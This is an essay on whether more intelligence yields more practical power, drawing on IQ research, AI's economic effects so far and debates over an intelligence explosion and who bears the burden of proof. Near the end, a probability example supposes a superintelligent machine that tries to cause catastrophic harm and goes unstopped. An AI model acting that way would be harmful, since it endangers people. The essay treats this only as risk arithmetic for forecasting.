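How much careful design can make up for missing knowledge depends on the kinds of mistakes the designer makes. Suppose a machine has 50 untested parts, each with a 95% chance of working as predicted. The chance that all of them work is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the designer includes three different versions of every part, and the machine needs only one of each to work, the chance rises to about 99%. But this assumes that the three versions fail independently. If the designer's simulations are wrong about a force that affects all three versions, the versions will probably fail together, and the extra ones won't help. An experiment could reveal that kind of mistake, but more simulations of the same type could not.

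One commenter on titotal's post imagines 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with perfect memories but no new experiments of any interest, and gives them about a 40% chance of designing a molecular factory that works. Any particular number seems hard to defend, because the outcome depends on whether the published data already contain what the designers need to know. If they do, a billion years ought to be more than enough. If the data leave several possibilities open, the designers will spend most of that time unable to choose between them.

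A superintelligence could probably arrange some experiments, so its progress would depend on how many rounds it needs and how long each one takes. Suppose people would need 600 rounds at one a month, or 50 years, to build the machine. A designer that learned ten times as much from each round would need 60 rounds, or five years. If robots also cut each round to a week, the work would take about 14 months. That designer would be far more capable than people, but it would still need 60 rounds of experiments.

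titotal doubts that experiments would speed up this much, because people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. A laboratory where robots did all of this would be a huge project in itself, and the AI couldn't use molecular machines to build it.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Few people have tried to put numbers into estimates like these. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra as expecting superhuman AIs to develop, within a year or two, technologies such as molecular machines or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI replies that this depends on how hard those technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing it. Although people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, they have hardly considered how difficult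 the technologies it is expected to build would be.

Epoch AI therefore proposes that some researchers pick a particular technology, define it precisely, and state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. The researchers would then estimate how long the technology would take to develop or what resources it would need. Changing the assumptions would show which ones matter. For example, if AIs that think a hundred times faster finish only slightly sooner, something other than thinking is holding the project up.

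Binder's work on a solar power system is the only public example Epoch AI could think of that combines a detailed design for a future technology with an analysis of how AI would change the timetable. Epoch AI says most researchers have instead studied the growth of the economy as a whole, which may reveal little about any one technology. Knowing that the economy will be a hundred times larger doesn't tell us whether anyone will be able to cure ageing. Others have designed future technologies in detail without considering how AI would affect when they arrive.

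Another objection is that nobody can predict technology so far ahead. Epoch AI points out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay radio and telephone signals around the world, which became practical about 19 years later. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful predictions and that the failed ones might look much worse.

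So far, the molecular factory is one of those failures. Tsiolkovsky's calculation needed little more than the laws of motion and the speed at which burning fuel leaves an engine, whereas the people who designed tools for diamond needed to know the behavior of a surface that almost nobody had managed to image. Estimates of this kind will probably be most reliable for technologies whose parts engineers have already tested.

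The last objection is that we can't model a mind far more capable than our own, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker instead, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, the same number of more capable AIs could too.

This works well for showing that a superintelligence could do something, but not that it couldn't. If a billion experts would still need fifty years, a superintelligence might need just as long, or it might find a faster method that none of them would have thought of. To rule out a faster method, researchers would have to show that no method can avoid the delay. They could do that for a side effect that takes five years to appear. It would be much harder for the first step towards a molecular factory, because nobody knows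 how many rounds of experiments that step would take.

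## What differences among people and the effects of AI so far show

Estimating what a future machine could build takes a lot of guesswork, but researchers have already followed tens of thousands of people of differing intelligence from school into adult life. If the returns to intelligence levelled off within the human range, we would expect the ablest people to achieve no more than those slightly below them. AI provides a second kind of evidence because it now exceeds people at some tasks, and economists can look for the effects.

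### Does more ability stop helping at some point?

Many people believe that intelligence helps up to an IQ of about 120, then makes no difference or even does harm. IQ scores rank people relative to one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130.

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested whether extra ability stops helping above some score. They used data going back to 1957 on 48,558 people from four studies in the United States and the United Kingdom, and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social lives. A straight-line relationship with ability accounted for 0.2% to 25.6% of the differences among people, depending on the outcome. Letting the line bend accounted for only about 0.1% more on average. They found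 no score above which extra ability stopped helping.

The straightness of the line means little, because a different scale of intelligence would bend it. But if extra ability brought no further benefit above some point, the line would be flat there on any scale. The evidence is much better for an IQ of 120 than for 150, because a sample of this size should include only about 66 people above 145.

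The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, concentrates on people near the top of the ability range. Very able children get almost everything right on ordinary school tests, so Stanley's team gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test for people four or five years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, report that 30% of those who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part later earned a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. Among those who scored at least 700, 50% did. About one child in 200 scores at least 500, and about one in 10,000 scores at least 700.

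*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) also looks at rarer achievements. It divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1% into quarters by their scores at age 13 and compared them over 25 years later. The top quarter had 3.01 times the bottom quarter's odds of holding a patent and 2.31 times its odds of an income in the top 5%, according to *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, a page from RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests. Three times the odds is a little less than three times as likely. For example, if 10% of the bottom quarter held patents, their odds would be 1 to 9, and tripling those odds would give 1 to 3, or 25%.

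Better qualifications do not seem to fully explain why high scorers do better. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 people from the top 1%. Among those whose highest degree was at the same level, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

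Ability was far from enough to ensure a patent, however. Of 320 people in the study who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 85% had none. One person in a similar group at Duke University had 43. If a study records only whether each person has a patent, 43 patents count the same as one, so the study could miss even a very large advantage at the top.

Some of these measures could also overstate the returns. Only 5% of people can be in the top 5% of earners, so a small difference in ability may decide who gets there without adding much to what anyone produces. The most able people also tend to get better teachers and laboratories, so the studies don't hold other resources fixed.

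### How small advantages add up

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests why a modest difference in ability might make a large difference to results. Suppose a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as the project needs, and each step takes twice as long as it would take a better programmer. The project then takes four times as long. In large projects, the steps need plans of their own, so the factor can keep growing.

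A cleverer person may also find an easier method. Suppose two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. You can work out how far the fly travels by adding up an endless series of shorter and shorter trips, but it is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Both methods give the same correct answer, which more intelligence can't improve. The compounding makes hard work faster, but it improves the result only where a better result is possible.

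The work of famous scientists suggests how much longer some discoveries might have taken without the ablest people. Second Thoughts reports that physicists generally think someone else would eventually have discovered special relativity, but that without Einstein general relativity might have come much later. It also cites Darwin's theory of evolution as an achievement of rare talent, but that example is less convincing because Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently before Darwin had published it.

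### Why the best-paid people aren't the cleverest

Studies of pay seem to show the opposite. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked 59,000 Swedish men's cognitive test scores at military conscription to their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of 115). The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

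This doesn't show that extra intelligence stops raising pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average ability of people at each level of pay, whereas the returns to intelligence are about what people at each level of ability achieve. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 are brilliant, and half of them become rich, compared with one in twenty of everyone else. The town will have about 55 rich people, only 5 of them brilliant, even though brilliance makes a person ten times as likely to become rich.

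Because of luck, the best-paid people can be less able, on average, than those just below them. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled people usually succeed anyway, so early luck adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people are much more numerous, and those who get a few lucky breaks can overtake the most skilled. Bol told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably both play a major role in top pay.

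Pay is also a poor measure of what someone contributes. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

The Swedish pattern may not hold elsewhere, either. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made a similar comparison in Finland and found that ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, who found the same among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden was different. Sweden and Finland may draw the line between wages and investment income differently, which would matter most for people with high incomes, or future top earners in Sweden may have made less effort on the test.

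Finnish men in the top 1% of earners scored, on average, at about the 80th percentile, so roughly one conscript in five scored higher than that average. These figures don't support the broader idea, which Marginal Revolution links to the Nordic result, that top performers in almost any field are extremely smart.

Inventions are a more direct indicator of practical power than pay is. Terviö cites research showing that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score in spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

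### Why physicists don't run the world

Political power may depend even less on intelligence than pay does. When Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many kinds of task, someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Patel concludes that training AI to be better at work such as coding won't necessarily make it powerful.

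Stalin's example shows why we have to hold other resources fixed when we compare intelligence. He had an army and a secret police, and a physicist with both would also have achieved more. Stalin began without them, though, so his rise is some evidence of ability. But as one reader replied on Dwarkesh Patel's website, history happened only once, and chance could easily have put some other ambitious person in charge.

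It is also not surprising that the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent. The world has roughly 200 national leaders. Even if people in the top 1 in 10,000 for intelligence were twenty times as likely as others to lead a country, we would expect fewer than one of the 200 leaders to come from that group.

Another reader asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, which suggests that gaining political power takes a fair amount of intelligence as well as charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks. It is harder to say whether having much more intelligence than that helps. One reader thinks Trump would be more effective with another ten IQ points, while another bets he would be much less effective, because pausing to think looks weak on television.

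Several replies argue that a superintelligence would not depend on other people the way a politician does, because it could divide a job among copies of itself and speak to every voter individually. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that physicists may know little about society and politicians little about physics, whereas thousands of copies of one AI could all understand both. Using copies would make it much easier to find capable and loyal deputies. But it would not make voters trust the AI or soldiers obey it, so Patel's point about authority still matters for power over people, though much less for designing a drug.

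Patel thinks intelligence matters more to groups than to individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that average IQ is much more closely related to a country's success than one person's IQ is to that person's income. Patel thinks this is because people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better. If so, studies of individuals understate the returns, because they leave out what each person contributes to everyone else. But some of the correlation may exist because richer countries have better food and schools, which can raise test scores.

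### Where the human range ends

None of these studies can show what happens beyond the intelligence of the most intelligent person. IQ doesn't provide a scale for that range, because a score is a rank among people. An IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and an IQ of 10,000 has no meaning.

We can't find the ceiling by extending the curve from human data. In the levelling-off formula P = Kx/(K + x), P is practical power, x is intelligence and K is the ceiling on P. Suppose that people's intelligence ranges from 1 to 2. If K is 100, power rises from 0.99 to 1.96. If K is a million, it rises from 1.00 to 2.00. We couldn't tell these curves apart by studying people, because differences in luck and background would hide such a small gap. The evidence that ability keeps helping up to the top of the human range makes a ceiling below that level unlikely, at least for work such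 as invention, but it is compatible with ceilings that differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Famous proofs and ordinary economic growth

AI is already better than the best people in at least some of mathematics. By late 2026 it had solved several famous open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years until an AI model disproved it (Noahpinion). Yet according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the late 1940s.

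Even perfect AI might not have raised the figure by much. A proof adds nothing to it until somebody uses the proof to make something. And if AI reduced the time for certain tasks to zero, but those tasks took up only 2% of working hours, the economy could produce the same output in 98% of the time:

1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02

Output per hour would rise by about 2%, no matter how intelligent the AI was. We also don't know how much output per hour would have risen without AI. If it would have risen by 1%, AI was responsible for about half of the growth.

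Still, many people expected more. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted in Noahpinion, met someone at a conference who would have assumed a few years ago that AI this capable would bring much faster growth. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is slow adoption. Most people may use AI every day, as Smith says in that essay, but they haven't reorganised their work around it. Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, yet productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. If AI is following the same course, companies that have reorganised around it should already be well ahead of similar companies that haven't. National productivity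 should then rise as others copy them, even if the models stop improving.

AI's abilities may also be too uneven to raise output much yet. Clifford Sosin, another writer quoted by Smith, says that AI does well at coding, mathematics and most administrative work because their problems are well behaved and the answers are easy to check. If AI can do nine of a job's ten steps, a person still has to do the tenth and may have to check the rest. Even companies that use AI heavily would then gain little until a new model mastered the missing step, and output should jump soon after. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reported in November 2026 that expert reviewers had rejected AI agents' papers, which fits this explanation.

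Or AI may lack complementary inputs, such as laboratories to test its ideas. If so, we would expect companies to pay more for test equipment and skilled technicians, since each would produce more with better ideas.

Finally, the returns to intelligence may be low, as Chollet suspects. Sosin thinks superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He suggests talking to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. But a conversation reveals only the abilities the listener can judge. A beginner who discussed chess with a grandmaster and a top engine might not know which played better.

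Sosin argues that the effects are small because a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. This is a claim about missing inputs, because more measurements would supply new facts.

### Telling the explanations apart

A shortage of other inputs and low returns to intelligence can produce the same results until someone provides more of the inputs. Suppose that some metals laboratories use an older AI model and others use a much more capable one, and that both groups discover 10 useful alloys a year. Every laboratory then gets ten times as many furnaces. If a shortage of furnaces was limiting the better model, its laboratories might now discover 100 alloys a year while the others discover 40. If the extra intelligence was of little use, both groups would discover about 40. Researchers would also have to check that the better model wasn't failing at some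 other essential step, since uneven abilities could also keep both groups at about 40.

Studies of a single workplace can show what happens once people adopt AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. This large gain came from a model far weaker than those of 2026, which supports the idea that slow adoption is part of the explanation.

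The least skilled support agents gained the most from the AI assistant, and the best gained very little. There may be a limit to how well anyone can do the job, because, as Second Thoughts points out, an agent can't talk faster than the customer. But the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so they had little to learn from it. To tell which explanation is right, the company would have to try a much more capable assistant and see whether the best agents improved too.

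Software is probably the best industry for testing whether the returns to intelligence are low. Its companies adopted AI early, the models are good at coding, and programmers can test most of their work on a computer within minutes. If models got much better over several more years but software became neither cheaper nor more useful, it would be hard to blame slow adoption, uneven abilities or missing equipment. In drug development, by contrast, the wait for trials alone could explain a decade of slow progress.

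## Who has to prove what about the step from smart to super-smart

Tests can only measure machines that people have built. Some writers have tried to place the ceiling by reasoning alone. They argue from the human level, evolution, the fact that everything has limits, or how useful intelligence has been so far. None of these arguments succeeds, so the question needs evidence, and people disagree about who has to supply it.

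### Is there anything special about the human level?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that physics and the theory of computation may limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think people are near those limits. He writes that it "would be surprising" if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. He added a second reason in a later reply to his critics, one of whom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had said it would be surprising if the lowest intelligence that can build a civilisation were also the highest possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the two were even close.

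These are good reasons to expect some headroom, but they don't show how much. Suppose we know only that the ceiling on some task lies between 1 and 1,000,000 times the best human performance. If every whole number in that range is equally likely, the ceiling is as likely to be above 500,000 as below it. If every tenfold step is equally likely instead, the halfway point is 1,000. Under this second assumption, lowering the top of the range to ten times the human level moves the halfway point to about 3. None of these assumptions treats the human level as special, yet they lead to very different answers.

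The human level is also special for some tasks because people designed them for one another. For example, a superintelligence can't read a handwritten letter any better than a person who has made out every word.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. They say intelligence made our species dominant, so natural selection should have kept increasing it until more of it stopped helping. But selection acts mostly on what helps an individual's own descendants. Suppose a slightly larger brain lets someone invent a trap that brings in 50 extra meals, which a band of 50 people shares equally. If the larger brain burns two extra meals' worth of energy, the band gains 48 meals, but the inventor loses one. Selection could therefore stop favouring bigger brains long before better ideas ran out.

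Intelligence might also be like dexterity. Nimble hands helped people outdo chimpanzees, but a robot with a thousand perfect hands would not obviously take over the world. An ability can matter enormously up to some level and very little after that, but we can't tell where that level is by comparing apes with people. Much of modern technology depends on precision that no hand could achieve, because the machines that make computer chips have to line up patterns to within a few millionths of a millimetre.

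### A ceiling can be very high

Some sceptics start from the fact that nothing can grow for ever. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that a machine could improve itself an infinite number of times and still remain below a fixed level. If its intelligence starts at 1 and its improvements add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, it never gets past 2.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that endless improvement must lead to unlimited intelligence. It doesn't show that the gains will be modest. If the first improvement again adds a half, but each later one is 99.9% as large as the one before, the limit is:

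1 + 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 501

Both machines have a ceiling, and only the rate at which their improvements shrink determines whether it is 2 or 501.

World population is an example of growth that couldn't last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a well-known 1960 model implied it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion people by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a period of sharply accelerating growth will have had a relatively modest effect on the total.

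A world population of 11 billion is finite, but it is nearly seven times the population in 1900. Someone who had planned the twentieth century's farms and cities on the correct principle that growth always ends would have built far too little.

### What a record of success can show

Another argument is that more intelligence will keep bringing more power because it always has. The table compares two curves that both fit the past. On the first, practical power y equals intelligence x. On the second, y = Kx/(K + x), with a ceiling K of 1,000.

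| Intelligence, x | Power with no ceiling | Power with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999 |

If the best people are at x = 1, the curves differ there by 0.1%. For a machine a hundred times more intelligent, the curve with a ceiling is still only 9% below the line without one. At x = 1,000 they differ by a factor of two, and the gap then grows without limit. A long record of good returns therefore fits both curves.

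Chalmers offers little evidence that small differences in ability lead to large differences in results. He compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad calls this evidence "local rather than global" because it covers only one point on the curve relating ability to results, at a time when nobody had yet made the easiest discoveries in computing. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

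Both objections are fair. The second also shows how much depends on what counts as "small". The difference between Turing and an average person may be small on a scale that includes mice, but Turing's work suggests that the difference in design ability was large.

Projecting a trend can mislead in the other direction too. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. On Fermi's orders, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone watching only the chart would have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time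 it had risen about 16,000-fold.

Fermi knew this in advance because he understood what caused the trend. It depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to, averaged over all neutrons, including those that escaped or were absorbed without splitting an atom. The reaction grows if this number is above 1 and settles down if it is below 1. At the final setting it was 1.0006. Nobody has found a similar number for intelligence, so a levelling-off or a rise in one period is weak evidence about the next.

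Ord gives a mathematical version of the same warning for machines that improve themselves. Let A be a machine's capability. In one model its rate of improvement is proportional to A^0.999, and in another to A^1.001. If both start at the same rate at A = 1, then by the time A has grown a thousandfold, the rates at that level differ by a factor of:

1,000^0.002 ≈ 1.014

That difference of 1.4% is far too small for any present measure of intelligence to detect. But capability becomes infinite at a definite date in the second model and never in the first. Ord concludes that returns over a finite range can't show whether the process will run away, unless we make strong assumptions about the curve's shape. They are still some evidence, and he suggests also tracking how the returns are changing and how quickly each round of improvement can be completed.

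### Stating exactly what must hold

If past returns can't settle the matter, it helps to know which claims would. Chalmers tries to state them for an intelligence explosion, in which each machine must be more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed margin. This requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

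McDermott objected that if the steps keep shrinking, the series will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out, because it defines each step as at least as large as the fixed margin. That is true, but it leaves open whether machines could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers recognises this, and calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue". In the original paper he lists ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, better minds might not be better designers, or the gains might diminish. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the final machine would be only about 21% more intelligent than the first.

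But the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. Chalmers suggests limiting it to a certain kind of AI and to a fixed number of steps, such as 100. If each step raises intelligence by 10%, 49 steps are enough to multiply it by 100.

Chalmers also separates an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. The first could grow explosively without the others improving. This may be the most useful part of his analysis in practice, because it makes the returns to intelligence a separate claim that somebody has to defend. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, but calls this a substantive open question.

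A ceiling on practical power would not necessarily be much of an obstacle. Suppose we want a hundredfold increase in power, starting from x = 1. With no ceiling, that takes the same 49 steps of 10%. On the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, intelligence has to reach about 111 instead of 100, which takes 50 steps, only one more.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a good test of this style of argument by applying the same form to teaching. If we taught someone to teach better than anyone alive, this "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. Chalmers says we may not know how to produce the first superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. Machines may differ from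 pupils in all these respects, but somebody has to show that they do.

Yudkowsky (2013) compares three outcomes, using Fermi's number as a metaphor. In a "fizzle", the number is below 1, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, and a machine that uses its gains to improve itself soon gains almost nothing more. Even millions of von Neumanns would accomplish little more than one. In a "combustion", the number is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In an "explosion", the number is far above 1, and one system improves so quickly that it gets far ahead of everyone else.

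Each outcome has some support in history. The first fits the slow progress on many computing problems, and the second fits the steady growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky supports the third by arguing that the evolution of human intelligence did not need exponentially more natural selection at each stage. He therefore wants people to say which past events their curve rules out. A curve that would have fitted the opposite history equally well gives no reason to expect any particular outcome.

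### Who has to supply the evidence

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence. He calls their prediction an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before we look at the evidence. He argues that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out. The predictions he disputes often involve extremely fast growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

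Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. He says that using AIs as researchers won't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the research problems and not from whoever works on them.

This seems only partly right. An idea can be hard for one kind of mind and easy for another. The ingredients of the 2026 algorithm for 3SUM had been available for more than forty years before an AI model put them together. A better mind may find plenty of easy ideas in fields that people had given up on. But it will also find the easiest ideas first and be left with harder ones, so Thorstad's point still counts against growth that continues through many rounds.

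How improbable a claim is in advance also depends on what we compare it with. Few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, which supports Thorstad. But machines have often ended up hundreds or thousands of times better than people at a particular task, such as lifting weights or doing arithmetic. A superintelligence that stopped improving far above our level would resemble those machines, so Thorstad's argument is much weaker against it than against an unending explosion. But he also asks why we should attribute "impressive and godlike powers" to a mind just because it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours, and that question applies to both cases.

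In a draft chapter called *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha puts the burden of proof on people who promise benefits. Some of them want to build AI faster even though its data centres will worsen climate change, because they expect a superintelligence to solve that problem later. She argues that this plan needs extraordinary evidence because it accepts a known harm for an unknown benefit.

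Her reasons are about usefulness as well as feasibility. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have the abilities that suit their lives, and more of some other ability might only use up energy. Climate change is hard largely because many people and countries would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable, and come in time, and she points out that no such solution may exist.

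She also doubts that current methods will lead to a superintelligence, though AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 weakens that doubt. That progress does little to answer her other question, because proving theorems doesn't make governments cooperate. But AI could help with climate change without persuading anyone to make sacrifices, for example by making clean energy so cheap that people choose it anyway. Someone who promises this would have to defend a claim about solar cells or reactors, which is easier to check than a claim about intelligence in general.

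Others put the burden of proof on whoever says a potentially dangerous technology is safe. Drug companies already work under such a rule. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If we treat AI the same way, the lack of proof that a superintelligence could do great harm is no reason to build one.

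Thorstad's position is about what to believe and the other two are about what to do, so the three mostly don't conflict. Someone could agree with Thorstad that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, agree with de Villiers-Botha that nobody should damage the climate for the sake of one, and still want AI companies to show that their systems are safe. If the companies had just raised money by promising that a superintelligence would cure every disease, they would find it hard to object that it is too speculative to worry about.

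### How far the returns have to go

What someone has to prove depends on how high a level of intelligence their claim covers, so it is better to assign the burden of proof claim by claim than to place it on one side for the whole debate.

Aviation shows the difference between predicting that a technology will reach a certain level and predicting that it will improve for ever. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. A prediction in 1910 that people would one day fly from New York to Paris within 24 hours required speeds of only about 150 miles an hour, and it came true. But anyone who predicted that aeroplanes would keep getting faster for ever was wrong, since the record for a piloted jet, about 2,190 miles an hour, has stood since 1976.

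A threshold claim is that some intelligence could achieve a particular result, while an unlimited claim is that more intelligence will bring more power at every level. If the ceiling K is 1,000, we can rearrange the formula to find the intelligence x needed for each result y, which gives x = Ky/(K − y).

| Power the result requires | Intelligence needed with no ceiling | Intelligence needed with a ceiling of 1,000 |
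|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 111 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 999 | 999 | 999,000 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | No amount is enough |

A ceiling on returns hardly matters for results far below it. A sceptic who proves that returns must level off somewhere has refuted the claim that they are unlimited, but has not yet addressed the claims in the first two rows.

A forecast of catastrophe needs the returns to intelligence to continue only until a machine could cause the harm in question. The harm might not even require a more intelligent machine. Ord notes that if AI made its own development ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year, which could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated beyond that. *Rebooting the singularity*, which summarises a reply to Thorstad and other critics, likewise argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis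 is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend.

The threshold can still be high. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. So showing that AI could break into computers, manipulate people or misfire weapons isn't enough to justify a forecast of human extinction, which needs much more support than a forecast of a million deaths.

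Capability is also only one part of such a forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that returns continue as far as the threshold, and if they do, an 80% chance that somebody builds such a machine, a 10% chance that it then tries to cause the harm, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it. The chance of the catastrophe is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02

Even if the forecaster proved that returns continue to the threshold, this would only double the answer, to 4%.

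The claim that a superintelligence will cure Alzheimer's disease is also a threshold claim, because it only requires the returns to intelligence to continue until they reach the cure. But people who promise a cure usually give a date. If they promise it within five years and the trials take twenty, they will be wrong, so they need evidence about how long the experiments will take as well as about what a superintelligence could work out.

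People who say that returns level off near the human level also bear a heavy burden of proof, because they are claiming that no possible mind could do much better. One clear success refutes this claim for a given task, as chess programs did for chess. Proving it requires ruling out methods that nobody has thought of, which is occasionally possible. OpenAI's proof about the Fourier transform covers every linear circuit, including those no one has designed. But nobody has a comparable proof about curing Alzheimer's or designing materials. A sceptic can avoid the burden by claiming less, for example that nobody has yet given good reason to expect a cure.

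The claim that power will grow without end has the heaviest burden of proof. A thousand new technologies would not prove it, because the next one might be the last. The physical limits on any mind also suggest that it is false. Hardly any practical question depends on it.

### How much evidence is enough

Governments and companies, unlike people who only want to know what is true, often have to decide before more evidence arrives, so the evidence they need depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. If the explosion would do $100 trillion in damage, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $1 trillion. If a hundred researchers cost $30 million a year, a year of their work would pay for itself by reducing that loss by 0.003%. Chalmers admits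 that the work might not reduce the loss at all, but says nobody could judge that without first doing some of it.

More expensive choices need better evidence. Suppose a government could hold back a new AI system for a year of testing, at a cost of 2 units. A disaster would cost 1,000 units, and testing would prevent half of the disasters that would otherwise happen. If p is the chance of a disaster without testing, the delay is worthwhile when:

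p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 2

This holds for any p above 0.4%.

Now suppose the government could instead build AI faster, doing 2 units of damage to the climate in the hope of a technology worth 10 units that it would not otherwise get. This gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 20%. Someone who thinks the disaster and the technology each have a 5% chance should therefore accept the delay and refuse the gamble. That person can consistently ask for much stronger evidence for the gamble than for the delay.

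The calculation should also include the harm caused by delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI system would quickly lead to a cure, and that getting the cure a year late would mean a loss of 100 units in lives. The expected loss from the delay rises from 2 units to 32, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a disaster is above 6.4%. If that chance is 5%, the government should now release the system. Evidence that intelligence brings large benefits can therefore weaken the case for a delay, though it may also raise the estimated chance of a disaster.

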